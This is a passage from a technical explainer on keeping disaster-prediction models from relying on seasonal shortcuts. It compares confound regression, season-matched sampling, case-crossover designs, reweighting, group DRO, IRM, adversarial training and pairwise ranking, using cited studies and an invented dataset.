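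An indicator for every calendar date would also work, but Simonsohn and Simmons point out that it uses 365 degrees of freedom instead of one, needs at least two observations per date, and makes no use of older weather records. The economist Devin Pope reran a study of convertible purchases with the historical average added and found that its result held. He noted that month and week indicators still help with other seasonal influences, such as holidays. Simonsohn and Simmons agreed and recommend using both the historical average and these indicators.

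### Why a control does not stop a model from using the season

Adding a control helps us interpret one weight, but the model predicts with all of its weights, so the seasonal part $(b+c)C$ in the equation above is still in the prediction under a different label. In the invented dataset, the historical average is 25 °C for every warm-half day and 10 °C for every cold-half day, so adding it lets the model identify the half of the year exactly. Logistic regression would correctly give temperature a weight of zero, but it would then predict an event on every warm-half day and miss all 20 cold-half events.

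With a simple additive model, the developer can fix this after training by giving every day the same value for the control. Steger and colleagues did something similar in South Tyrol by setting the terms for year and place to zero. In the invented example, if the historical average is held at 17.5 °C, only the wind changes the prediction from day to day.

Holding the half-year constant does not work reliably with a flexible model, because the model may have learned the season from temperature as well as from the half-year control. A random forest, for example, considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. With half-year, temperature and wind as inputs, a common default is to consider one feature per split, so about a third of the trees would split first on temperature, close to 17.5 °C. Those splits would remain when the half-year is held constant.

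### Regressing the season out of each feature

Another method, confound regression, removes the season from the features and is standard in medical research. For each feature, the developer fits a linear regression that predicts the feature from the confounder, then keeps only the residual, the part the regression does not predict. If the confounder is the half of the year, this means subtracting the feature's average for that half from each value.

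Regressing out the season works for temperature in the invented dataset but backfires for dry wind. Dry wind blows on 62% of warm-half days and 38% of cold-half days. If dry wind is coded as 1 and its absence as 0, the regression subtracts 0.62 from each warm-half value and 0.38 from each cold-half value.

| Kind of day | Wind before | Wind after | Share that are event days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm half, no dry wind | 0 | −0.62 | 63% |
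| Cold half, no dry wind | 0 | −0.38 | 10% |
| Warm half, dry wind | 1 | +0.38 | 90% |
| Cold half, dry wind | 1 | +0.62 | 37% |

The wind feature had two values and now has four, one for each combination of wind and half-year. A decision tree can separate all four and recover the seasonal rule, which is 80% accurate. Logistic regression can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as the feature increases, so its accuracy stays at 70%.

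*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect systematically. The study used the outcome itself as the strongest possible confounder and regressed it out of the features of ten public datasets. Prediction should have become harder if the method worked as intended, and with logistic regression it did. But scores rose on 7 of the 10 datasets with random forests, 8 with single decision trees, 7 with neural networks and 5 with a nonlinear support vector machine.

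On data about bank customers, the AUC of a decision tree with at most two levels of splits rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the regression. Removing a confounder can legitimately improve scores by uncovering a real signal that it had masked. To check whether this had happened, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature before the regression, which destroyed its link with the outcome. The tree then had an AUC of 0.48 without the regression and 0.99 with it, so the information must have come from the regression.

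Real confounders are only partly correlated with the outcome. Hamdan and colleagues simulated confounders whose correlation with the outcome ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, and found signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets. They also tried to identify attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. When they regressed out only the depression score, the AUC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when the features were shuffled. The depression score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, close to the 0.60 correlation between the half of the year and events in the invented dataset.

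They identify two causes of leakage. Features with few distinct values, such as counts or rounded measurements, can leak as the invented wind does. Skewed or two-peaked features can leak because subtracting an average shifts one group's values into a gap between the other group's values. The risk grows with the number of features.

Daily rainfall has both properties, since it is zero on many days and very large on a few. On a dry day, subtracting the climatology leaves exactly the negative of the average for that date. If the average is 1 mm in July and 3 mm in January, dry days become −1 mm in July and −3 mm in January, and a tree can use these values to identify the month. Rainfall anomalies can therefore reveal the season more clearly than the original measurements. Dividing by the climatology instead keeps every dry day at zero.

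Later evidence is mixed. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 66 measures of mental performance from the speech of 231 people. Only two seemed predictable, both timings from a test of connecting numbered and lettered points, and those scores were lower without the regression. The team attributes the difference to leakage. The highest score explained 26% of the variation, but it did not differ significantly from the scores of shuffled features. Replacing linear regression with other removal methods did not reliably solve the problem. The two studies share several authors, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

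Confound regression does not always leak. *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy of Four-Class Gait-Based Differential Diagnosis in Neurodegenerative Disease* (2026) regressed age and walking speed out of 37 measures of how people walk, and the AUC fell from 0.832 to 0.756. Deleting the nine features that measured absolute durations instead gave almost the same AUC, 0.755, which suggests that the regression leaked little.

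A developer who uses confound regression should fit it on the training data only. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (2024) found that fitting it on training and test data together lowered scores, so this mistake can also hide a real effect. The developer should then compare scores with and without the regression, and repeat the comparison with shuffled features, a check that *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) also describes. A score above chance on shuffled features indicates a possible leak, but the check can miss one. In one of the simulations by Hamdan and colleagues, shuffling within each group of the confounder revealed a leak that ordinary shuffling had not detected.

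### Season-matched sampling

Season-matched sampling keeps the features the same and changes which event-free days the model learns from. The developer counts the events in each part of the year at each place, then draws event-free days in the same proportions. In the invented dataset, that means 80 event-free days from the warm half and 20 from the cold half. Event days and event-free days then both average 22 °C, and the correlation between temperature and events falls from 0.53 to 0. The season no longer helps to predict the label, so training should not lead even a flexible model to rely on it. Matched test sets follow the same principle but only measure a model's reliance on the season.

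Most weather archives have plenty of event-free days, so it is easy to draw different ones. The matching needs narrow bins, though, because days matched only by month can still differ by 11 °F, as the start and end of March do in Philadelphia.

Matching works better when combined with anomalies. In the version of the invented dataset where event days are 2 °C warmer, the true effect of heat within each half of the year is 0.125 in log-odds per degree. After matching, logistic regression on the raw temperature would estimate only about 0.04, because the 15 °C difference between the halves now acts as noise. With anomalies, the same regression would recover roughly the full effect.

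### Comparing an event day with nearby days

Epidemiologists take matching further with the case-crossover design, which Malcolm Maclure introduced in 1991. It compares each event day with nearby days for the same person or place. *An Introduction to Epidemiologic and Statistical Methods Useful in Environmental Epidemiology* explains that anything that changes slowly, such as a person's age or smoking history, is the same on all the days compared. For disasters, slope, soil and distance to a road would be held constant in the same way.

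The usual model is conditional logistic regression, which estimates the chance that the event fell on the day it did and not on one of the comparison days:

$$P(\text{event on day }0)=\frac{e^{\beta x_0}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the weather on day $j$, $\beta$ is its effect, and the sum runs over the event day and its comparison days. Anything that is the same on all these days multiplies the top and bottom equally and cancels out.

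Braeye and Hens (2020) recount in *Optimising the case-crossover design for use in shared exposure settings* that researchers first compared each event day only with earlier days. When temperatures are rising, as in spring, earlier days are nearly always cooler, so heat appears dangerous even when it has no effect. Using days both before and after the event reduces this bias but does not remove it at the ends of the study period. To solve this, researchers later divided the calendar into fixed blocks and compared each event day with other days in its block. *Extreme heat and pediatric health in a warming world* (2025) uses such blocks to compare children's emergency visits in Ontario on extremely hot days with visits in the same area on three or four other days, which fall on the same weekday in the same month and year.

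Braeye and Hens tested whether such blocks remove the season completely. They combined real Belgian weather from 2004 to 2017 with 2,277 simulated cases of Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia. The chance of a case depended on the weather six days earlier, a seasonal cycle and a long-term trend. They repeated the simulation 5,000 times. Blocks made of the same weekday in the same month gave biased estimates of temperature's effect, because temperature and the seasonal risk still changed together within the month. Adding a yearly wave to the model removed the bias but made real effects harder to detect. Three-week blocks are another option, but they leave fewer comparison days.

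For disasters, the greater drawback is that the comparison also removes slow causes. Comparing 30 December with 16 December for the Marshall fire would show the effect of the wind but almost nothing about the drought, which was much the same on both dates. The design also cannot show which places are more dangerous, since it never compares one place with another. Once a slope has failed or a patch of forest has burned, the days after the event may no longer be suitable for comparison. Steger and colleagues compared each landslide only with earlier days, spread across months and years, which avoids much of the bias from a rising or falling season and keeps some contrast in slower conditions.

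### Heat waves and power outages

In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Extreme Heat Waves*, Berk and Braverman (2024) used a similar design to separate extreme heat from ordinary summer weather. They divided part of the Pacific Northwest into 144 cells and compared the last four days of June 2021, when a record heat wave struck, with periods 4 days earlier and 30 days later in the same cells. The predictors came from satellite measurements taken 14 days before each period.

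Each comparison period has a weakness. Four days earlier, the heat wave may already have been building. Thirty days later, the normal weather had changed. Seattle had 1.9 inches of rain in June and none in July. When the later period was the comparison, a random forest misclassified just over 5% of cells. Berk and Braverman repeated the analysis around Phoenix, comparing early July 2023 with early July in the two previous years, and the error rate was just under 4%.

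These rates are probably a poor guide to how well the model would do in the next heat wave. All the heat-wave cells in each region share the same dates, so any measurement that differed between those dates and the comparison dates can separate the two groups. The same leakage inflated the scores of the US East Coast power-outage models. Matching on season does not prevent it, and the Phoenix analysis does not test for it, because Berk and Braverman trained a new model there. A fairer test would hold out a whole heat wave from training.

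Fatehi, Biswas and Nazari (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Power Outages during Extreme Events*, also restrict their sampling by season, but they do it to find more examples of extreme conditions. For each severe outage in a Michigan county, they search the same calendar month and the month on either side for periods with the most similar weather, then add these periods to the training data. This gives the model more cases to learn from but does nothing to weaken a seasonal shortcut, because it adds no event-free periods for comparison. If most severe outages come in certain months, the added examples come from around those months too. Fatehi and colleagues tested their models on a single flood in June 2020, so their results don't show how the models would perform at an unusual time of year.

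### Restoring usable probabilities

A model trained on season-matched data gives probabilities that are wrong for real use. In the matched version of the invented dataset, half the days in each season are event days, so the model gives any day with dry wind a 70% chance of an event. The developer can correct this without retraining by replacing the odds in the sample with the real odds for each season:

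$$L_{\text{real}}=L_{\text{model}}-\ln\frac{n_{1,s}}{n_{0,s}}+\ln\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

Here $L$ is the log-odds of an event, $n_{1,s}$ and $n_{0,s}$ are the numbers of event and event-free days in the training sample for season $s$, and $\pi_s$ is the real share of days in that season with an event. The middle term is zero when $n_{1,s} = n_{0,s}$. The last term is the log of the season's base odds.

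Suppose the 100 invented events came from 20 years of records, with about 3,650 days in each half of the year. Events then occurred on 2.2% of warm-half days and 0.55% of cold-half days, so the base log odds are −3.80 and −5.20.

| Kind of day | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Warm half, dry wind | 70% | 5.0% |
| Warm half, no dry wind | 30% | 1.0% |
| Cold half, dry wind | 70% | 1.3% |
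| Cold half, no dry wind | 30% | 0.2% |

The correction deliberately puts the season back at its real strength, a factor of about 4 in the odds, rather than the 16 in the original training set. A cold-half day with dry wind now ranks above a warm-half day without it. The correction also restores the differences between seasons that strict matching would hide, which is why Steger and colleagues objected to drawing equal numbers of wet days from every month.

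The base odds come from the event record, so if observers missed most winter events, the corrected winter probabilities will be too low. But this error affects only one number per season, which the developer can adjust if better counts become available. Dividing the year into short seasons leaves few events in each. With only three recorded events in a month, the base odds could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so it is better to smooth them across neighbouring months.

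The alarm threshold needs as much care as the probabilities. Berk and Braverman had heat waves in 50% of their examples, compared with 13% of the days in June 2021. When they reweighted the training data to match June, the error rate rose from just over 5% to nearly 14%, and the model missed nearly ten heat-wave cells for every false alarm. Correcting the probabilities after training would have a similar effect if the threshold stayed at 50%. In the invented example, a threshold of 2% would flag only dry-wind days in the warm half and miss every event in the cold half, as the original model did. A threshold of 1.2% would flag dry-wind days in both halves and catch 70 of the 100 events, but about 97% of its alarms would be false.

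## Training methods meant to ignore the season

Developers sometimes cannot change the data but can still change how the model trains on it. For example, an electricity company may supply a fixed set of days with and without outages, and no spare outage-free days to match by season. Several methods try to stop a model from relying on a known confounder, such as the season. They usually need a label for the confounder on every example, which is easy to add here because each example has a date. It is harder to tell whether the methods' assumptions hold for seasons.

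### Reweighting the examples

Reweighting makes some examples count more than others in training, so that season and outcome become independent in the weighted data. Each example gets the weight

$$w(y,s)=\frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $s$ the season. The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if season and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it is in the training set. In the invented dataset the top is always 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

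| Group | Days | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-half events | 80 | 0.625 | 50 |
| Warm-half event-free days | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Cold-half events | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Cold-half event-free days | 80 | 0.625 | 50 |

In the weighted data, the season no longer helps predict the outcome but dry wind still does, so the best yes/no rule is the wind rule.

The price is noisier estimates. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted days that would give about the same precision:

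$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{200^2}{160\times0.625^2+40\times2.5^2}=128$$

The effective sample shrinks quickly when off-season events are scarce. Suppose only 5 of the 100 events fell in the cold half of the year and only 5 of the 100 event-free days fell in the warm half. Each cold-half event would then count as much as 19 warm-half events, and the effective sample would be 38. The five cold-half events would make up half of the weighted evidence about event days. About one time in six, two or fewer of those five would have dry wind by chance, and the model would underestimate the effect of wind.

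Dividing the year more finely or balancing by region as well as season makes this worse. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the general point that giving a small group more weight does not add the variety it lacks, and that groups shrink further with each additional confounder. Counting one windy December fire ten times gives the model no information about other winter fires. The model's probabilities also need the same correction by season as those of a model trained on season-matched data.

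### Minimising the worst group's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst:

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ a group with $n_g$ examples, and $\ell$ the loss on one example. Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) write the same kind of objective for climate models in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?*, with regions or climate regimes as the groups. Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that, in practice, training uses all the groups at every step but gives more weight to those with high past losses. The weights therefore depend on the model's errors as well as the number of examples in each group.

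For a seasonal shortcut, each group must combine a season with an outcome. The table shows the accuracy of two rules on the invented dataset.

| Rule | Warm events | Warm event-free | Cold events | Cold event-free | All days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm half means event | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Dry wind means event | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours the seasonal rule. Group DRO favours the wind rule, which is right on 70% of days in its worst group, compared with 0% for the seasonal rule. But if the developer used the two halves of the year as the groups, the seasonal rule would be right on 80% of days in each, and group DRO would not correct the model's reliance on season.

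Group DRO assumes that a high loss means the model has neglected a group, but a group can also have a high loss because its labels are bad. If half of the cold-half events had the wrong date, the method would concentrate on days that no model could predict.

Another problem is that large networks can memorise the rare groups. In one of Delzer and Bender's experiments, an ordinary network correctly classified every training image but only 1.8% of new images in the group where it did worst. Reweighting has this weakness too, because multiplying some of the training losses by 2.5 changes very little once they are all close to zero. The usual remedies are a strong penalty on large weights and stopping training early.

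### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, meaning every part of the data that was collected under different conditions. A common version adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial R_e(c f)}{\partial c}\bigg|_{c=1}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $R_e(f)$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $f$ gives the log-odds of an event, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if making all the log-odds a little larger or smaller would not improve the predictions in that environment.

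IRM can reject the season only if the link between season and events differs between environments. Suppose a second region has 50 event days and 50 event-free days in each half of the year, with dry wind as common on each kind of day as before. A warm-half day is then an event day 80% of the time in the original region and 50% in the new one, while a day with dry wind is an event day 70% of the time in both. With a large enough penalty, IRM would keep the wind and drop the season, provided the region could not be inferred from the model's other inputs.

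Months and years are poor choices of environment for this purpose, although they seem natural. If the environments are the two halves of the invented year, a model that uses season and wind gives the right probabilities in both. That model incurs no penalty and has the lowest loss, so training still produces a model that uses the season.

| Environments | What differs between them | Likely effect on a seasonal shortcut |
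|---|---|---|
| Months | How common events are | Stays, because the date explains the difference |
| Years | Weather, but seldom the timing of the season | Mostly stays |
| Regions with different event seasons | The link between season and events | Can disappear |
| Single storms or fires | Details of each event | Stays if the events share a season |

Developers can also divide the data one way for training and another way for evaluation. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) treats years as the training domains for satellite images and measures robustness across regions. Developers could train a disaster model with regions as the domains and then report its errors by season.

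### Hiding the season from the network

In adversarial training, one part of a network turns the inputs into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which another part predicts the event. A third part, the adversary, tries to predict the season from the same numbers. The objective is

$$\min_{r,h}\ \max_a\ \Big[L_{\text{event}}\big(h(r(x))\big)-\lambda\,L_{\text{season}}\big(a(r(x))\big)\Big]$$

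where $r$ produces the representation, $h$ predicts the event and $a$ is the adversary. Training rewards $r$ for being useful to $h$ and useless to $a$.

This works if the real causes give no information about the season. In the invented dataset, however, dry wind is more common in the warm half of the year because events are more common then. An adversary could guess the half-year correctly 62% of the time from the wind alone, so a strict version of the method would have to weaken the wind signal as well. The developer can avoid this by training the adversary separately on event days and event-free days, as the partial confounder test does when it compares days. Among event days, dry wind is equally common in both halves, so it no longer reveals the season. Reweighting the days first has the same effect.

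### Retraining only the last layer

In deep feature reweighting, the developer trains the network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group. The smallest group limits that number, so the invented dataset would provide 20 days from each of the four groups, or 80 in all.

Retraining only the last layer assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the real causes and only gives them too little weight. That may be true if the season only slowed the network's learning about the wind, but not if it prevented that learning. *BiasFlow* (2026) adds that good accuracy on the group where the network does worst does not show that the rest of the network has stopped representing the misleading feature. A network with a retrained last layer could therefore go back to using the season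 if someone later fine-tuned it on ordinary, unbalanced data.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Delzer and Bender tested group DRO and last-layer retraining on nine image datasets. Eight of these had 1,000 images and a strong shortcut, with only eight examples of each rare group for training and two for choosing the settings. Across the nine datasets, group DRO raised accuracy, with every group counted equally, by an average of about 7 percentage points, and last-layer retraining raised it by about 4. Last-layer retraining helped most, by 10 points, on the one dataset that had 93 examples per group to retrain on.

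The results were also erratic. On one dataset of faces, group DRO lowered accuracy in the worst group from 7.3% to 4.8%, although it is meant to raise it. Delzer and Bender consider two examples per group too few to choose a model reliably, and a developer with two winter fires in the validation data would have the same problem. Their experiments may understate how well both methods work, because they applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut and retrained the last layer on images already used to train the network.

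The most consistent method in their study generated images altered so that the shortcut no longer worked. An unbiased model labelled them in place of a human expert. The method would be hard to use for disasters because no expert can look at an invented January day and say whether a fire would have started.

Comparisons without a planted shortcut are less encouraging. The best-known early one is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). It tested models on pictures of objects in four artistic styles, holding out one style at a time. Ordinary training averaged 85.5% accuracy, group DRO 84.4%, adversarial training 83.7% and IRM 83.5%, according to the figures reprinted in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026).

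Newer tests on data that change over time gave similar results. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| School yearbook photographs | 92.1 | 86.4 | 90.2 |
| News headlines | 69.4 | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Titles of research papers | 42.8 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
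| Satellite images of land use | 32.8 | 30.8 | 30.5 |

Ordinary training also beat both methods in the worst future year on all four datasets, although group DRO is designed for worst cases. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise finds that IRM and group DRO tend to make more very large errors than the alternatives on photographs from wildlife cameras. In *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a set of night-time wildlife photographs from Japan, the same region is hardest under both ordinary training and group DRO.

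*FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison to disaster data. It tested models that predict hourly evapotranspiration, the water that plants and soil release into the air, from weather and satellite data at 207 measuring towers. The tests covered later years, unfamiliar sites and the 40 hottest sites. The skill score is the reduction in error relative to linear regression, measured at a site near the bad end of the range (the 90th percentile). An ordinary neural network scored 0.17 and XGBoost 0.16, while group DRO scored 0.02. CORAL, which makes the spread and correlations of the internal features similar across sites, tied with the ordinary network. MMD, another method that aligns features, scored −0.25.

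Group DRO did particularly badly at the hottest sites. Its error for weekly averages there was 7.3 in the benchmark's units, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary network and 6.6 for a constant prediction.

Fries and colleagues also scored the models on anomalies, or departures from each site's average seasonal cycle. In later years at familiar sites, the best models cut the hourly error of a constant prediction from 13 to about 6.4, but they cut the error on anomalies only from 2.9 to 2.4. Much of the apparent skill seems to come from regular cycles. Changing the training objective did little to improve predictions of anomalies, and no training method stood out on them.

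In a counterexample from drilling, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predicted damaging drill vibrations from 60-second series of surface measurements. They treated each well as an environment and tested on wells left out of training. Adversarial training improved on the baseline by 10% and IRM improved on it by 8%, and the share of severe vibrations detected rose from 20% to 60%.

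One possible reason for the difference is that the physics of a vibrating drill is much the same in every well, so a rule that ignores the well loses little, whereas seasons can change the risk itself. The benchmarks where ordinary training did better may also have contained no single strong shortcut for the methods to remove. A seasonal shortcut is strong and easy to label, which favours these methods, but off-season events are few, and a similar shortage made Delzer and Bender's results erratic. A developer who tries one of these methods should compare it with the simpler option of ordinary training on season-matched data.

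### Removing event-specific clues from disaster posts

Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, applied a related idea to models that sort Twitter posts about disasters into categories such as damage to infrastructure or requests for help. A model trained on posts about a flood in Jakarta may learn to link the city's name or a hashtag with a category, and that link is useless in the next flood.

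The researchers trained two models together. The bias model received only the event-specific parts of a post (names, hashtags and numbers), while the main model received the whole post. During training, the combined prediction gave the bias model a weight of 10%, so it could account for some of what those clues predict. They then dropped the bias model and used the main model alone. They also hid event-specific words at random during training and gave the main model a separate attention component for each type of disaster.

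All the test events came after the training events. The table gives macro F1 scores in percent. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each category, then averages the results over the categories.

| Method | HumAID (19 events) | CrisisLex (26 events) | TREC-IS (33 events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial training | 69.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Hiding event-specific words only | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
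| Full method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

The full method raised scores by 2.1 to 4.4 points, but only part of that gain came from the bias model. Removing the bias model lowered scores by 0.5, 1.7 and 0.4 points. Simply hiding the suspicious words worked better than adversarial training on two of the three datasets.

The study does not isolate season. Its models classify posts about past disasters, and Seeberger and colleagues list shifts over time among the biases still to address. One could adapt the design by giving a bias model only the date and removing that model after training. Temperature would be harder to handle than a hashtag, because it can both indicate the date and be a real cause of a disaster. The adapted design could also fail as another method they tried did. That method trained the bias model separately beforehand, and its scores fell to between 20 and 26, probably because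 the bias model had learned useful information as well as bias, leaving the main model too little to learn.

### PyroAdapt and comparisons within a day

In PyroAdapt, Jiang and Sun retrain a wildfire model on similar past examples, pairing each fire example with a non-fire example. The training penalises the model for ranking the non-fire example higher.

The Yosemite test used nine grid cells and twelve weather measurements. The model trained on 62,460 cell-days up to 2020 and predicted 3,285 cell-days in 2021, of which 363 had fire. The best version raised the AUC from 70.3% to 71.5% and the AUPRC from 21.2% to 22.9%. Guessing would give an AUPRC of 11%. A control that used fixed weights for the examples instead of pairs scored slightly below the original model, with an AUC of 70.0% and an AUPRC of 21.0%. Over three test years, ranking by pairs raised the average AUC from 73.1% to 74.2%.

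The California version covers 666 cells, with training data from 2002 to 2021 and a test in 2022. Here both members of a pair come from the same day. If the model's score is the sum of a part for the date, $b(t)$, and a part for the place and its conditions, $q(t,i)$, the date cancels out of the comparison:

$$\big[b(t)+q(t,i)\big]-\big[b(t)+q(t,j)\big]=q(t,i)-q(t,j)$$

Raising every score in July therefore gains nothing in this stage of training. When each model could flag 34 cells a day, the best version caught about 3,210 cell-days with fire, 344 more than a model retrained on the same examples without pairs. Average precision (equivalent to the AUPRC) within each day rose from 21.6% to 24.6%. With all days pooled, it rose only from 20.1% to between 20.7% and 20.9%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

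PyroAdapt does not isolate the effect of season either. The California model still receives the time of year as an input, and its original training let it learn a seasonal rule. Retraining on same-day pairs may not remove that rule. The main results include neither a version without the date nor separate scores for winter. The daily ranking compares places on the same day, so it would not reveal a seasonal offset.

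The pairing itself could still help against a seasonal shortcut. The invented dataset has 10,000 possible pairs of an event day and an event-free day. In 6,400 of them, the event day is in the warm half of the year and the event-free day is in the cold half, so the seasonal rule ranks them correctly. The reverse is true in only 400. If training uses only the 3,200 pairs from the same half, knowing the season no longer helps the model rank them. Pairs from the same day remove more than they need to, because they also remove the contrast between a windy day and a calm one. Pairs from the same calendar month in different years would keep that contrast.

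### The case against forced independence

The main objection to all these methods is that real causes, such as dry vegetation, snow cover and campfires, vary with the season. A model that has to ignore the season loses any information about these causes that its other inputs do not provide, and does worse on ordinary dates, as the wind rule does in the invented dataset.

Forcing a model's scores to be independent of the season can remove even the effects of causes included in its inputs. In the version of the dataset where event days are 2 °C warmer, heat accounts for about two thirds of the difference in log-odds between the two halves of the year. A model whose scores had to be equally high in both halves would lose that part of the difference too.

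This objection is right about a model that reports a single number, but a developer can report two. A two-part model adds a seasonal base rate to a score for the day's conditions:

$$\text{log-odds of an event}=b(s)+q(x,s)$$

The base rate $b(s)$ comes from real event rates, as in the correction for season-matched data. The within-season score $q(x,s)$ comes from a model trained on matched, reweighted or paired data, so it measures how dangerous a day is compared with others at the same time of year. In the 20-year version of the invented record, a cold-half day with dry wind has a total risk of only 1.3%, but by the within-season score its odds are 2.3 times the average for that half of the year.

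Theory offers some support for giving the model the season as an input. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) argues that when the relation between inputs and outcome differs between domains, including the domain as an input can strictly improve predictions. IRM and group DRO use that information only in training. The argument also supports letting $q$ depend on the season, since dry wind may matter less when snow covers the ground. But off-season events are too few to estimate many such differences, so it makes sense to start with one wind effect for the whole year and add season-specific effects only where the data clearly support them.

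Users of the two-part model still have to make the hardest decision, which is what score should trigger an alarm. An alarm based on the total risk could still miss every winter event. An alarm based on the within-season score alone would catch 14 of the 20 cold-half events in the invented record, but it would go off on about 55 days every winter half-year. Better measurements of dry vegetation would reduce that number, and no change to the training objective can replace them.
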